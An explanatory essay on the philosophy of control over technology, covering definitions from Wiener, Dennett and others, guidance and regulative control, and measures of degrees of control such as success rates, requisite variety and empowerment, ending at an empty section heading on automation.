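# Degrees and Transfer of Control over Technology

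## What it is to control something

Control is the ability to bring something into a desired state and keep it there despite disturbances. People have control over tools, vehicles and their own limbs and, less directly, over what other people and machines do on their behalf. Engineers study control to build systems that hold a course or a temperature. Philosophers came to study it mainly by asking when a person is morally responsible for an action, and lawyers ask about it when a machine has hurt somebody. Control over technology is complicated because it can be divided and transferred. Several people may share control of a machine, or one person may give it a task and later find that he cannot take the task back.

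On Monday, a car's owner steers it. On Tuesday, a chauffeur drives while the owner sits in the back and says where to go. On Wednesday, software drives to an address the owner has typed in. On Thursday, the owner sits at the wheel while the car coasts downhill. He is happy with its speed and direction and touches nothing, though he could brake at any moment. Who controls the car on each day?

On Monday, the owner drives the car and clearly controls it. On Tuesday, a chauffeur drives, and both the chauffeur and the owner seem to control the car. *A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) distinguishes direct from indirect control. Someone who turns the steering wheel has direct control over where the car goes, while someone whose chauffeur is willing and able to follow instructions has indirect control over it. A post on the AI Alignment Forum (tsvibt, 2022) calls the underlying relation transmission: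 X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. On Wednesday, software replaces the chauffeur. Whether the software controls anything, or is only what the owner uses to control the car, depends on the definition of control.

The coasting car comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he held that the driver does control the car, or in his word guides it. It is enough that the driver is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could do so more or less effectively. Frankfurt wanted to know what separates an action from a mere movement of the body. He looked at the person's relation to the movement while it is going on, whereas most of his colleagues looked at what had caused it. He thought behaviour is purposive when something is ready to compensate for forces that would throw it off course, and that a movement is an action when that something is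 the person. Carter reports his example of a pupil widening as the light fades, which is purposive although the person does not guide it.

A person can control a thing while doing nothing to it. Di Nucci defends Frankfurt's view in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) and gives a further reason for wanting a passive form of control: if controlling were always something we do, explaining doing in terms of control would be circular. But readiness to intervene has to be effective, so sitting within reach of the brake is not enough for guidance in Frankfurt's sense. In 2018 an experimental self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian with a safety driver on board, and Nyholm observes that the driver seems not to have had enough control to prevent it.

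### Three definitions

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics and named it after the Greek word for a steersman, thought of control as a kind of steering. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) summarises his 1948 view of control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal. For example, a helmsman who sees the bow drift to port moves the rudder, checks the effect, and uses what he sees to decide what to do next. He repeats this for as long as he holds the course.

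In *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett says that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. On this definition, control is an ability, which somebody may have without using it. An agent who can get only one result does not have control. The range covers only normal states, so a driver can control her car even though she cannot make it fly.

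Chin and colleagues wanted a definition of control that would fit governments and schoolteachers as well as petrochemical plants. They define being in control as being able to choose plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. Goals that are a "foregone conclusion" do not count. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. The "entity" sets the goal, and the "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach it; the two may overlap. The definition deliberately leaves out a controlled object like Dennett's B. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry, so influence over things is not what people ultimately want from control.

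Nobody controls the sunrise, and all three definitions give that result. Wiener's feedback loop is missing because no correction anyone makes can affect the Earth's rotation. On Dennett's definition, a person who wants the sun to come up tomorrow doesn't control it, because it would come up even if she wanted it to stay down. Chin and colleagues need an extra clause to exclude outcomes that would happen anyway, since a sunrise is an attainable goal and a person who adopts it will see it reliably achieved.

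A lottery win is the opposite kind of case, where the outcome is anything but certain and the winner gets exactly what she wanted. She did not control the draw. She learned the result only when nothing she did could alter it, she could not have made the drum yield whichever number she liked, and she could not do it reliably. (On a definition that Kearns sets out in a poster on control, an agent controls an outcome to the degree that her attitudes make it probable, provided they also cause it in the right way. The winner would then have a sliver of control, perhaps one part in many millions, which for most purposes comes to the same.)

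A cheat who weights the balls beforehand is harder for Wiener to explain. The cheat surely controls the draw, but there is no feedback, because he need not watch the draw or correct anything while it runs. Engineers call this open-loop control, and a toaster on a timer is an everyday example. Nise's textbook definition of control, which Chin and colleagues quote, mentions a specified input and a desired output but not feedback. Feedback is better understood as the usual way to control a process despite disturbances than as what control consists in, since a process that nothing disturbs can be controlled without it.

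The definitions clearly disagree about the thermostat. Wiener treats it as a model case of control because it measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off and measures again. On Dennett's definition, the thermostat would have to want something. Dennett was willing to ascribe wants to simple devices when doing so helps to predict them, but even then the thermostat only wants the one temperature on its dial, while the person who turns the dial can have eighteen degrees or twenty-two. Chin and colleagues, whose example is an office building kept within two degrees of 20°C, deny that the thermostat sets and gets goals of its own, because someone outside it set the goal and the thermostat is part of the system that person uses to achieve it.

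This disagreement is partly about the word "control". *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, a 2024 paper on law and computation, draws much the same distinction between agents, which generate their own goals, and control systems, which receive theirs from a designer or a process of selection. But it uses "control" for both, because it holds that control requires only a target and a direction, towards the target or away from it. We could say instead that the thermostat regulates the room and the tenant controls it, without losing any facts. For Wednesday's car, what matters is where the goal came from. If the owner typed in the address, the software is in the same position as the thermostat. Chin and colleagues allow that an AI system could be an entity if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, and they do not require it to be conscious.

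| | Wiener: regulation by feedback | Dennett: any normal state one wants | Chin and colleagues: setting and getting goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner steers | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Chauffeur drives | Chauffeur; also the owner, if he watches the route and corrects it | Chauffeur; also the owner, as long as the chauffeur obeys | Owner for the destination, chauffeur for the driving |
| Software drives | Software | Owner, but only over the states he can select | Owner, using the software as his system |
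| Car coasts | Owner, as long as he watches the road | Owner | Doubtful |

The entry is doubtful because Chin and colleagues treat being in control as an active state that requires someone or something to be performing actions, and they class a goal that inaction would reliably achieve as a foregone conclusion. On a straight, empty hill, the car will descend as the driver wishes whether or not he is paying attention, so their definition, strictly applied, implies that he lacks the control Frankfurt says he has. They could reply that watching the road is already an action, or that on any real hill the good outcome depends partly on the driver being ready to brake. The second reply is probably true, but it concedes Frankfurt's point, because it bases the driver's control on what he would do if something went wrong.

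Attainable goals raise a different worry. Suppose the software will drive the car to only two places, the office and the airport, and the owner is so used to this that he never wants to go anywhere else. He then reliably achieves the attainable goals he sets. Chin and colleagues let the goal-setter and the context determine which goals are plausible, so their definition gives little ground for denying that he is in control. Dennett's definition gives much more, because a car's normal states include standing outside almost any house in town, and this owner can bring about only two of them. That makes it the better starting point for questions about control of a particular machine. It doesn't cover disturbances, and Wiener's helmsman helps there, since a car that one can put in the right lane but not keep there in a crosswind is hardly under control. Control includes both the ability to reach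 a range of states and the ability to hold them against disturbance, and it comes in degrees because an agent can have more or less of either.

### Causing, influencing, having authority and being responsible

*Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) uses ballistic trajectories and remote control to show that causation and control are different things. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does, but once it has left the barrel, she can do nothing about a gust of wind. A drone pilot also acts from far away, but she keeps control of the drone in flight. Dennett explains that she can do so only because feedback loops give her current information about what each push of the joystick has done.

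Causing a thing by intending it is not enough to control it either. In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd imagines Frankie, a baseball player so bad that at practice he hits the tee more often than the ball. Frankie shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings, and hits one. His intention caused what he intended, but he would very likely have missed if the ball had come in one mile an hour faster or an inch higher. For Shepherd, an agent in control could do it again, even in somewhat different circumstances. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) offers a similar test for control over one's own actions. A person passes if they would not have acted without the intention, and would have acted the same way with it in other similar circumstances. Frankie meets the first condition but fails the second, because with the same intention he would rarely hit another home run.

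Philosophers of action call such cases deviant causal chains. In one that Shepherd takes from Alfred Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator, but the intention upsets him, and his hand shakes and knocks it over. Everyone agrees that he lacks control, but not on what follows from this. Shepherd thinks a good account of control can rescue the theory that actions are movements with the right mental causes, because it would define "right". Di Nucci thinks the cases show that mental causes are the wrong place to look for what makes a movement an action, though he admits that an intuition about control does not by itself refute the theory.

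Influence is weaker than control because it need not bring about what the influencer wants. Rain and children fighting in the back seat can both influence a car's path without controlling it. Some social theorists hold that influence is all anyone ever has over a complex system. Watson and Brezovec argued in 2025 that outsiders can only "perturb" such systems, never command them. Chin and colleagues reply that somebody who understands how a system reacts, and intervenes in ways that reliably bring about what he wants, has imperfect but meaningful control over it. That seems fair, since a passenger can get to the station by directing a chauffeur, who is also a complex system.

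Authority is a right, and people can have it without the ability to exercise it. Military writers often use "control" to mean this right. Niven, quoted by Chin and colleagues, defines control as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. Nominal control is the formal right to decide or intervene, and effective control is the actual ability to do so. A car owner asleep in the back seat has nominal control, because he still has the right to tell his chauffeur to stop, but the chauffeur has effective control while the owner sleeps. Someone can also have effective control without any right to it, as a car thief does.

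Control is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the standard example of a drunk driver who causes a crash when he is no longer capable of controlling the car. He is still responsible, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. A person whom others have brainwashed, on the other hand, may steer with great skill and not be to blame for where he goes. In law, strict liability requires little more than a causal connection, while criminal liability usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

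### Guidance control and regulative control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use a driving lesson to try to identify the kind of control that moral responsibility requires. Sally is learning to drive in a car with two sets of controls. She steers to the right, and the instructor lets her. If she had tried to go any other way, he would have used his own controls to make the car go right. Sally has what they call guidance control over the car's going right, because she steers it that way herself, for her own reasons. She lacks regulative control, which would include the power to make the car go somewhere else. A driver alone in an ordinary car normally has both.

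Guidance control seems to be enough for blame. If Sally turns right to frighten a cyclist, she can hardly excuse herself by mentioning what the instructor would have done. This conflicts with what Frankfurt called the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) attacks the principle with a similar case, in which someone waits in the background to force a choice that the agent then makes unprompted.

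But the instructor, like Frankfurt's driver on the hill, is doing nothing, is satisfied with the car's direction, and is ready and able to intervene. If readiness to intervene is guidance, the instructor seems to be guiding the car as well, and the turn is not obviously Sally's alone. Di Nucci argues in another paper that Frankfurt's two ideas are incompatible, and that Frankfurt's counterexample works only if one gives up his account of action. On Dennett's definition, the instructor controls the car and Sally does not, because only he can put it into whichever state he wants. Regulative control is therefore closer to control of a machine. We use guidance control to decide whose action the turn was, and whether she must answer for it.

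Guidance control has two conditions. The process that leads to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism, must respond to reasons, and it must be the agent's own. Responding to reasons requires both receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the difference with an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help and knows he could help without serious risk, but stays indoors. He is receptive to the reason to help, but his phobia stops him from acting on it. Potent drugs, brain lesions and addiction can also prevent a person from responding to reasons.

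Sally can be responsive even though she could not have made the car go left, because the test concerns her mechanism and leaves out the instructor. The test is whether her own deliberation, working as it actually did, would have led her to steer differently if there had been a strong reason to, such as a child on the road to the right. Passing it shows that her mechanism already has this disposition, much as a glass on a shelf is already fragile. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that it does not mean she has the power to bring about the hypothetical situation.

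Fischer and Ravizza require more receptivity to reasons than reactivity to them. The reasons a person would recognise must form an intelligible pattern and include some moral ones. Someone who saw one child on the road as a reason to brake, but not two, would fail this test. Reactivity requires only that the mechanism would react to some sufficient reason in some possible situation. They thought that a mechanism able to react to one such reason is able to react to any, which is the least convincing step in their account. An agoraphobic who would leave the house only if it were on fire does react to one sufficient reason, but few people would conclude that he is free to walk to the shops. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this difficulty by requiring recognition of strong reasons and action on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, but they then have to specify how broad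 that range must be.

The ownership condition deals with people whose mechanism responds to reasons well enough but was produced by brainwashing, indoctrination or subliminal persuasion. To make a mechanism her own, a person must take responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions have effects in the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and she must base these views on appropriate evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add the case of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. The coin doesn't respond to reasons, but she knowingly chose to rely on it and cannot blame it afterwards. They also treat machines as parts of the mechanism through which people act. It remains open whether guidance control is enough for responsibility even in the ordinary human case. Taylor (2010) argues in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes* that it is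 not.

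## How one agent can have more control than another

An experienced driver has more control over a car than a beginner. She is better at holding it in its lane in heavy rain, fitting it into a tight parking space and stopping it where she wants. It is harder to compare a mechanic in the back seat, who may know exactly why the car is pulling to the left but has no way to correct it, with a front passenger who knows nothing about cars but has a hand on the handbrake. It is unclear which of them has more control, or even whether the question has an answer.

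Nyholm thinks control varies in directness, robustness and several other aspects. An owner who steers a car controls it more directly than one who instructs a chauffeur. Control is more robust when an agent can keep it across a wider range of circumstances. A skilled driver stays in control in good or bad weather, whether tired or alert, while a less skilled driver may need to be rested and on a dry road.

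How directly an agent controls something is a poor guide to how much control the agent has. A car owner who drives badly may get to the station more reliably by telling a chauffeur to go there than by driving. Very direct control can even harm the person who has it. Nyholm borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order. A passenger on a motorway tells it to stop, and it stops abruptly in traffic and causes a major crash. Her direct control over the brakes reduced her control over whether she got home.

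### Adding up the aspects of control

Nyholm's further aspects are five, though he allows that there may be more:

- fit: whether the thing does what one values, wishes or instructs
- understanding: whether one understands it, and in how much detail
- monitoring: whether one can observe what it is doing
- intervention: whether one can steer it, and how precisely, how often and how easily
- change: whether one can alter it, update it or stop it

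Someone who fully has all five aspects of control, and keeps them in almost any circumstances, has maximal control. People usually have less than that, or different people hold different aspects. Nyholm's main example is artificial intelligence. There may be nobody who fully understands the patterns inside a neural network, and its developers may lose the control they have in a laboratory once the system is working outside it.

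Can we add the five into one amount? Ines, for example, has run a furnace at a glassworks for twenty years. She understands how it behaves, watches the gauges and adjusts the heat, but she cannot shut it down because the cut-off is in a locked room across the yard. Paul, a security guard, has the key to that room and knows which switch to throw, but he could not tell a normal reading from a dangerous one.

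If we score only understanding and the power to stop the furnace, each from 0 to 1, Ines might get 0.9 and 0, and Paul 0.1 and 1. If understanding has weight *w* and stopping has the rest, Ines's total is 0.9*w* and Paul's is 0.1*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 − 0.9*w*. Paul has more control if *w* is below 5/9, about 56%, and Ines has more if it is above. We can't determine *w* from facts about the furnace. The scores are no better grounded than the weight, because there is no unit of understanding, and it is unclear what it would mean for Ines to understand the furnace nine times as well as Paul.

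Better scores would not fix the method, because the aspects do not contribute separately to control. An astronomer who hopes for an eclipse on Tuesday and gets one has no control over it, yet she gets full marks on three of the five aspects, because the eclipse fits her wishes, she understands it thoroughly, and she monitors it through a telescope. Understanding and monitoring add to control only when the agent can act on them, and a stop switch gives more control to someone who knows when to press it. Multiplying the scores would correctly give the astronomer zero, but it would also give zero to Ines, who adjusts the heat all day and lacks only the cut-off.

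The astronomer example also raises a doubt about whether fit is always an aspect of control. The eclipse fits her wishes, but nobody controls it, just as nobody controls the sunrise. Fit counts towards control only if the thing would have behaved differently had her wishes been different. Nyholm's phrase "aligns with, or tracks" covers both mere agreement with one's wishes and this stronger relation, but only the stronger one is an aspect of control.

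Some agents can still be compared. If one agent has at least as much of every aspect as another, and more of at least one, she has more control. This ranking is what mathematicians call a partial ordering, because it leaves some pairs unranked. The experienced driver ranks above the beginner, but neither Ines nor Paul ranks above the other. If the five aspects varied independently and without ties, one of two agents would lead on all five in only one comparison in sixteen. The true figure is probably higher, since people who understand a machine tend to be the ones who watch it and work its controls. But an employer can easily separate these aspects by training one person and giving the switch to another.

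Ines and Paul are easier to compare once we name an aim. Paul has more control over whether the furnace is off within five minutes, while Ines has more control over whether the glass stays at working temperature through the night. If the aim is to shut the furnace down when it becomes dangerous and at no other time, neither can do much alone.

### Success across circumstances

On Shepherd's account, an agent's degree of control is relative to a particular intention. It is the rate at which she would succeed across a large and well-selected set of circumstances in which she has that intention and tries to act on it. The circumstances are hypothetical, so she can have control that she has never used.

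Shepherd illustrates this with a darts player, Bill, who aims at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and lands within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a throw must land to count as a success. A rival who hit the bullseye only 8 times but landed within an inch of it 60 times would have less control than Bill by the strictest standard but more by the one-inch standard. Comparing their control therefore requires specifying what counts as achieving the aim, as well as the aim itself.

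The result of a single attempt is weak evidence of how much control an agent has. Shepherd describes a basketball player, Becky, who wants the ball to drop through the hoop without touching the rim. One shot hits the back of the rim, bounces oddly, grazes the top of the backboard and falls in. Another is closer to what she intended but rolls round the rim and out. Shepherd denies that she exercised more control over the shot that went in, because an odd bounce was responsible for the basket. Likewise, an operator whose plant stays safe on 99 days out of 100 may be contributing nothing, if it would have been equally safe without her. Shepherd counts something as a success only if it is an exercise of the agent's own causal powers.

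He distinguishes several kinds of control by what varies between circumstances. We assess an agent's narrow control by keeping her surroundings fixed and varying her own condition, such as her attention, thoughts and tiredness. For wide control, we vary her surroundings too. An amateur darts player may throw well only in his own pub with his own darts, while a professional throws well in most places with most darts. Nyholm's robust driver has both kinds of robustness, since she copes with tiredness and bad weather, but a driver could easily have only one.

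Shepherd also separates hot control, which an agent has when urges or fears interfere with what she is doing, from cold control, which she has without them. Nic, for example, makes 91% of his free throws, but he misses one with no time left, his team one point behind and the crowd screaming. Shepherd thinks it would be odd to blame a lack of motivation, since Nic was presumably trying as hard as he could. He lacked the ability to calm his nerves and take his usual shot. At the other extreme, Michael Jordan scored 38 points with the flu in a game of the 1997 basketball finals. Someone who chooses an operator for a dangerous machine based on calm practice sessions has measured cold control, and may also need to know how much hot control the operator has.

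The choice of circumstances can reverse a comparison. Suppose that Anna and Ben are ferry captains, and that each intends to dock without touching the quay. Anna succeeds 99% of the time in clear weather and 40% of the time in fog. Ben succeeds 85% of the time in both. If *f* is the share of dockings that take place in fog, Anna's overall rate is

0.99(1 − *f*) + 0.40*f* = 0.99 − 0.59*f*

and Ben's is 0.85. Anna's is higher when *f* is below 0.14/0.59, or about 24%. In a harbour with fog on one day in ten she succeeds about 93% of the time and has more control than Ben. In a harbour with fog on one day in three she succeeds about 79% of the time and has less. Neither captain becomes any better or worse at docking by moving from one harbour to the other.

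Shepherd thinks control can really belong to the captain, although this example may suggest otherwise. He compares control to causal powers, which plausibly belong to a thing in itself even though we have to mention other things to describe them. Anna's two success rates stay the same wherever she goes, while the single figure of 93% or 79% also depends on the harbour.

An average also hides how much each captain's success depends on the weather, which robustness is supposed to capture. We could instead count the kinds of weather in which each captain is in control, but then we need to decide how often a captain must succeed to count as being in control. If the standard is 80%, Ben's control is more robust, because he meets it in both kinds of weather and Anna meets it in only one. If the standard is 90%, Anna's is more robust, because she meets it in clear weather and Ben never does. A passenger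 who cares most about the worst case will prefer Ben whatever the standard, since his lowest success rate is 85% and Anna's is 40%.

Suppose Anna is allowed to stay at sea until the fog lifts. If her aim is to dock cleanly today, each day she waits is a failure. With fog on one day in ten, waiting lowers her success rate at that aim from 93% to 89%. It can still look like a large gain in control, because she docks cleanly on 99% of the attempts she makes.

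The ferry example is easier than most because a harbourmaster can count foggy days, whereas many of Shepherd's circumstances have never occurred. If we give each kind of weather the same weight, Anna succeeds 69.5% of the time. If we then divide fog into thin, thick and freezing, and she still succeeds 40% of the time in each, her overall rate falls to about 55%, although only the labels have changed. Shepherd's conditions for selecting circumstances do not prevent this. He says a set of circumstances is well selected if it gives an interesting measure of control. The set must be large and must fix the agent's powers in some principled way, for example by specifying whether she has her tools with her, but whoever measures control still has to decide what is interesting.

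Shepherd accepts something close to this conclusion. He doubts that any precise quantity corresponds to a person's total control. When people say that one darts player has much more control than another, he thinks, they are often assuming normal circumstances or typical performances. Even so, his account improves on adding up aspects of control, because the weights on circumstances sometimes correspond to facts that one can look up, such as the number of foggy days in a year. No such fact seems to settle how much understanding should count relative to a stop switch.

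A success rate for one aim does not measure the range of things an agent can do, which has to be counted. A captain whose ferry can use only one berth, and who docks there 99% of the time, has less control than a captain who can reach any of ten berths almost as reliably.

### Counting responses and reachable states

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, derived the law of requisite variety by counting disturbances and the responses available to meet them. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (Ashby, 1991), a posthumous reprint, applies the law to the control of complex systems. *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety*, an online commentary, quotes the passage in which Ashby presents regulation as a game. A player called D picks a disturbance. A second player, R, sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome of each pair. In Ashby's first table, R can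 always get the outcome it wants by answering 1 with β, 2 with α, and so on.

Other tables are less favourable. Suppose a boat can meet eight different winds, its rudder has only two settings, and under either setting each wind would push the boat onto a different heading. Whatever rule the helmsman follows, he has to use the same setting for at least four of the winds, and those four produce four different headings, so he can't reduce the number of possible headings below four. To hold a single heading in all eight winds, he would need at least eight settings, including one that corrected for each wind.

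It is usual to measure variety in bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. Eight winds are three bits, two rudder settings are one bit, and the difference is two bits, or four headings. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference page on cybernetics, states the general rule as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(E) is the variety of the outcomes that matter, V(D) the variety of the disturbances and V(R) the variety of the responses. K is the variety that passive buffering removes before the regulator does anything. If a heavier keel made the winds indistinguishable in pairs, it would remove one bit and lower the minimum from four headings to two. The page sums the law up in a phrase: "only variety can destroy variety".

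The law limits how much control an agent can have, but it doesn't show that any agent reaches that limit. A helmsman with four settings could in principle reduce the eight headings to two, while one with two settings can reduce them to four at best. The helmsman with four settings may still do worse if he is half asleep or misjudges the wind, because the calculation assumes that he knows which wind he is facing in time to respond. Chin and colleagues therefore treat requisite variety as one of four things an agent needs in order to be in control. The others are the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole. They also count more than the available responses as variety, including how often a system can intervene and whether its decisions use the power it has.

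The simple form of the law also gives every disturbance equal weight, so a light breeze that blows every afternoon counts as much as a hurricane that comes once a century. This is the same problem as with the foggy days.

More seriously, the law limits how few outcomes a regulator can produce, regardless of which ones they are. By this measure, a helmsman who holds the boat steadily on a course for the rocks does as well as one who holds it on a course for home. What counts as a disturbance or a response also depends on whose side one takes. Prison guards see an escape attempt as a disturbance and a locked gate as a response, while the prisoners see the gate as the disturbance. One can draw up the same table for both sides, so only someone's goals can settle which player is the regulator.

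Half a century later, *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure that counts what an agent can bring about. It was meant as a general measure of how well placed an agent is, applying equally to a bacterium in sugar, a chimpanzee with high social status and a person with money in the bank. One clue came from the board game Othello, in which players improved once they realised that it helps to have many moves available. Counting moves is not enough, though, because two moves may have the same effect and one move may have different effects on different occasions.

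They therefore treated action as a way of sending a message. The agent chooses a sequence of *n* actions, the world does whatever it does, and *n* steps later the agent reads its own sensors. If the reading reveals which actions it chose, the message has got through. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that the agent could send to itself in this way:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

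Here *A* is the sequence of actions and *S* is the later sensor reading. The mutual information, *I*(*A*; *S*), is the average number of bits the reading contains about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could assign probabilities to the possible sequences. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a communication channel.

A lift that serves four floors and always goes to the one the passenger selects gives her log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of control. Adding a second button for the ground floor doesn't increase this. If the lift ignores the buttons and picks a floor at random, she has 0 bits, however many floors she visits. Unreliability reduces her control but doesn't always eliminate it. If a lift serves two floors and goes to the wrong one a tenth of the time, she has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

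The calculation assumes that the agent is free to choose any sequence of actions, and that the odds of each result are known. It also depends on the number of steps, so which of two agents has more control can change with the time allowed. Within a minute, a man in a rowing boat can turn in any direction, while the captain of an oil tanker can hardly alter course. Over a week, the captain has more control over where he ends up, because the tanker could reach any of a hundred ports and the rowing boat could not.

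A stranger assumption is that only effects the agent can perceive count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, he will never know that he has this control, and it adds nothing to his empowerment. The researchers made this assumption deliberately because they wanted a measure that an organism could use without an outside view of the world. It suits their question of how sensors and limbs might evolve to fit each other, but not questions about machines and the people they hurt. Someone who opens a sluice gate and leaves town before the flood has no empowerment over the village downstream, although she certainly controlled whether it flooded. For most purposes, it would be better to apply the same mathematics to the state of the village instead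 of her sensors.

Empowerment does not depend on anyone's goals, wherever it is measured. Klyubin and colleagues describe a creature living in total darkness that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Evolution that selected for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash was useful in the ordinary sense. Similarly, suppose one passenger in a self-driving car can set the cabin lights to any of sixteen colours, and another can decide whether the car makes an emergency stop. The first has 4 bits of empowerment and the second has 1, but hardly anyone would say that the first has more control over the car in any sense that matters.

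Two agents can have equal empowerment even when one has more control. Suppose a chauffeur can take any of four roads but always takes the one his employer names. They each have 2 bits of empowerment over the route, even though the car goes where she wants and not where he wants.

We can easily add goals back to these measures. We could group outcomes by what the agent cares about, so that sixteen colours of light count as one state and a crash and a safe stop count as two. For Ashby's law, we could mark some outcomes as acceptable and ask how often the regulator reaches one of them, which would make the law very similar to Shepherd's success rate. Both changes make the figure depend on a particular agent's aims. Without them, the counts measure how much difference an agent could make, which is often useful to know, especially when nobody yet knows what the agent will want.

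### Degrees of reasons-responsiveness

All these measures take the agent's aims, if she has any, as given. Guidance control, which Fischer and Ravizza thought responsibility requires, concerns how she comes to act as she does. They specified how responsive to reasons a person must be to be responsible at all. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, extend this account to explain why one person can be more responsible than another.

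Marcia promises to collect a friend from the airport and does not turn up. She has serious but not debilitating depression, and that day she has trouble getting off the couch. On a later trip, Thomas makes the same promise and breaks it because one of his favourite films is on television. Both know they ought to go. Thomas seems more to blame, even if they drive equally well and either would reach the airport 99 times out of 100 once on the road.

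Thomas and Marcia both meet Fischer and Ravizza's minimum, since each recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern and would react to at least one sufficient reason. Even Marcia would leave her apartment if it were on fire, or if someone credible rang to say that she would win a million dollars by going out. Coates and Swenson compare the two by how different things would have to be for each to react to a sufficient reason. It might have been enough for Thomas to feel slightly less lazy or for the television schedule to be slightly different, whereas Marcia would have needed something like the fire or the million dollars. In terms of possible worlds, which they take from the philosopher David Lewis, the nearest world in which Marcia reacts to a sufficient reason is further from the actual world than the nearest one in which Thomas does. They think this is also what it means for keeping the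 promise to be harder for her.

People also differ in how well they recognise reasons. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a convenience store. Both would have walked away if they had noticed a security camera, so they seem equally ready to react to reasons. Coates and Swenson think that Alexandra is less responsible because a normal fourteen-year-old recognises fewer moral reasons than an adult, and in a less intelligible pattern. They compare her to someone with little money who sees that a $1,000 ticket is too expensive but not that a $500 ticket is. They admit that their cases don't fully separate recognising reasons from reacting to them, since teenagers also have trouble controlling impulses and depression also dulls the recognition of reasons.

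If people who recognise fewer reasons are less responsible, bigots may seem to be excused too easily, since they often fail to see any reason to treat everyone as equals. Coates and Swenson answer that a person's history matters. Someone who dulled his own moral sense by repeatedly choosing to think hateful thoughts is responsible for having dulled it, much as the drunk driver is responsible for being unfit to drive. They accept that someone whose upbringing never gave him the chance to see those reasons is somewhat less responsible.

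Distance between possible worlds is awkward to measure. Suppose a lottery official picked up the phone to offer Marcia the million dollars, then put it down again. The world in which she leaves the apartment is now very close, yet she is no more to blame than before. Coates and Swenson discuss a related case, in which a neuroscientist stands ready to force a murderer's decision but never needs to. They reply that only the causes that actually lead to the act matter. The same reply should apply to the official's call. But once we ignore how nearly the call took place, we are left with how strong a reason it would take to get Marcia to leave, and we could have measured that without talking about distance.

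Looking only at the nearest case can also mislead. Suppose Thomas would have gone to the airport if the film had been a little duller, but nothing else would have moved him, not even news that his friend had been hurt. The nearest case in which he reacts is close to the actual one, so he counts as highly responsive. If we instead used a success rate like Shepherd's, measured across many different reasons, he would count as hardly responsive. The second answer seems better, although it brings back the problem of choosing the circumstances.

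Some philosophers think that responsibility does not come in degrees. Coates and Swenson report that Fischer and Ravizza themselves treat it as a threshold, so that a person either has enough control to be responsible or does not, and only blameworthiness varies in degree. On that view, Marcia and Thomas are both responsible, but Thomas deserves more blame. The disagreement is partly about wording, since both sides accept the difference in blame and can say that Marcia's depression accounts for it.

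The disagreement is not entirely verbal, because responsibility also matters for praise. If Marcia had dragged herself off the couch and driven to the airport, most people would give her more credit than they would give Thomas for the same trip. But if depression makes her less responsible for what she does, she should get less. A threshold theorist can say that both are responsible and that difficulty reduces the blame for failing and increases the credit for succeeding. Coates and Swenson could reply that if Marcia got up, she was more responsive to reasons that day than we had supposed. Even if that is so, it would at best make her credit equal to Thomas's, and her credit seems to be greater.

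The threshold view still needs a scale, because its defenders must say how much responsiveness is enough. For reactivity, Fischer and Ravizza require a reaction to only one sufficient reason. The philosopher Michael McKenna, whose proposal Coates and Swenson find plausible, requires reactions in more than one possible scenario, which leaves open how many. English criminal law uses both a threshold and a scale. A killer whose mental condition meets the test for insanity is not guilty, while one who doesn't meet it but is substantially impaired can have a murder charge reduced to manslaughter.

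## Whether more automation means less human control

Two agents that control the same thing may seem to divide a fixed amount of control between them. If so, a machine's share and its user's share always add up to one, and whatever the machine gains, the user loses. A car that steers itself would then take some control from its driver, and a car that also brakes would take more.

Giving someone else control over something can increase one's own control over it. A car owner who drives badly, for example, can gain control over her route by hiring a chauffeur, although he then controls it too. Control differs in this respect from the driving on a long trip, where every mile that one person drives is a mile that the other does not.

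### Scales of automation

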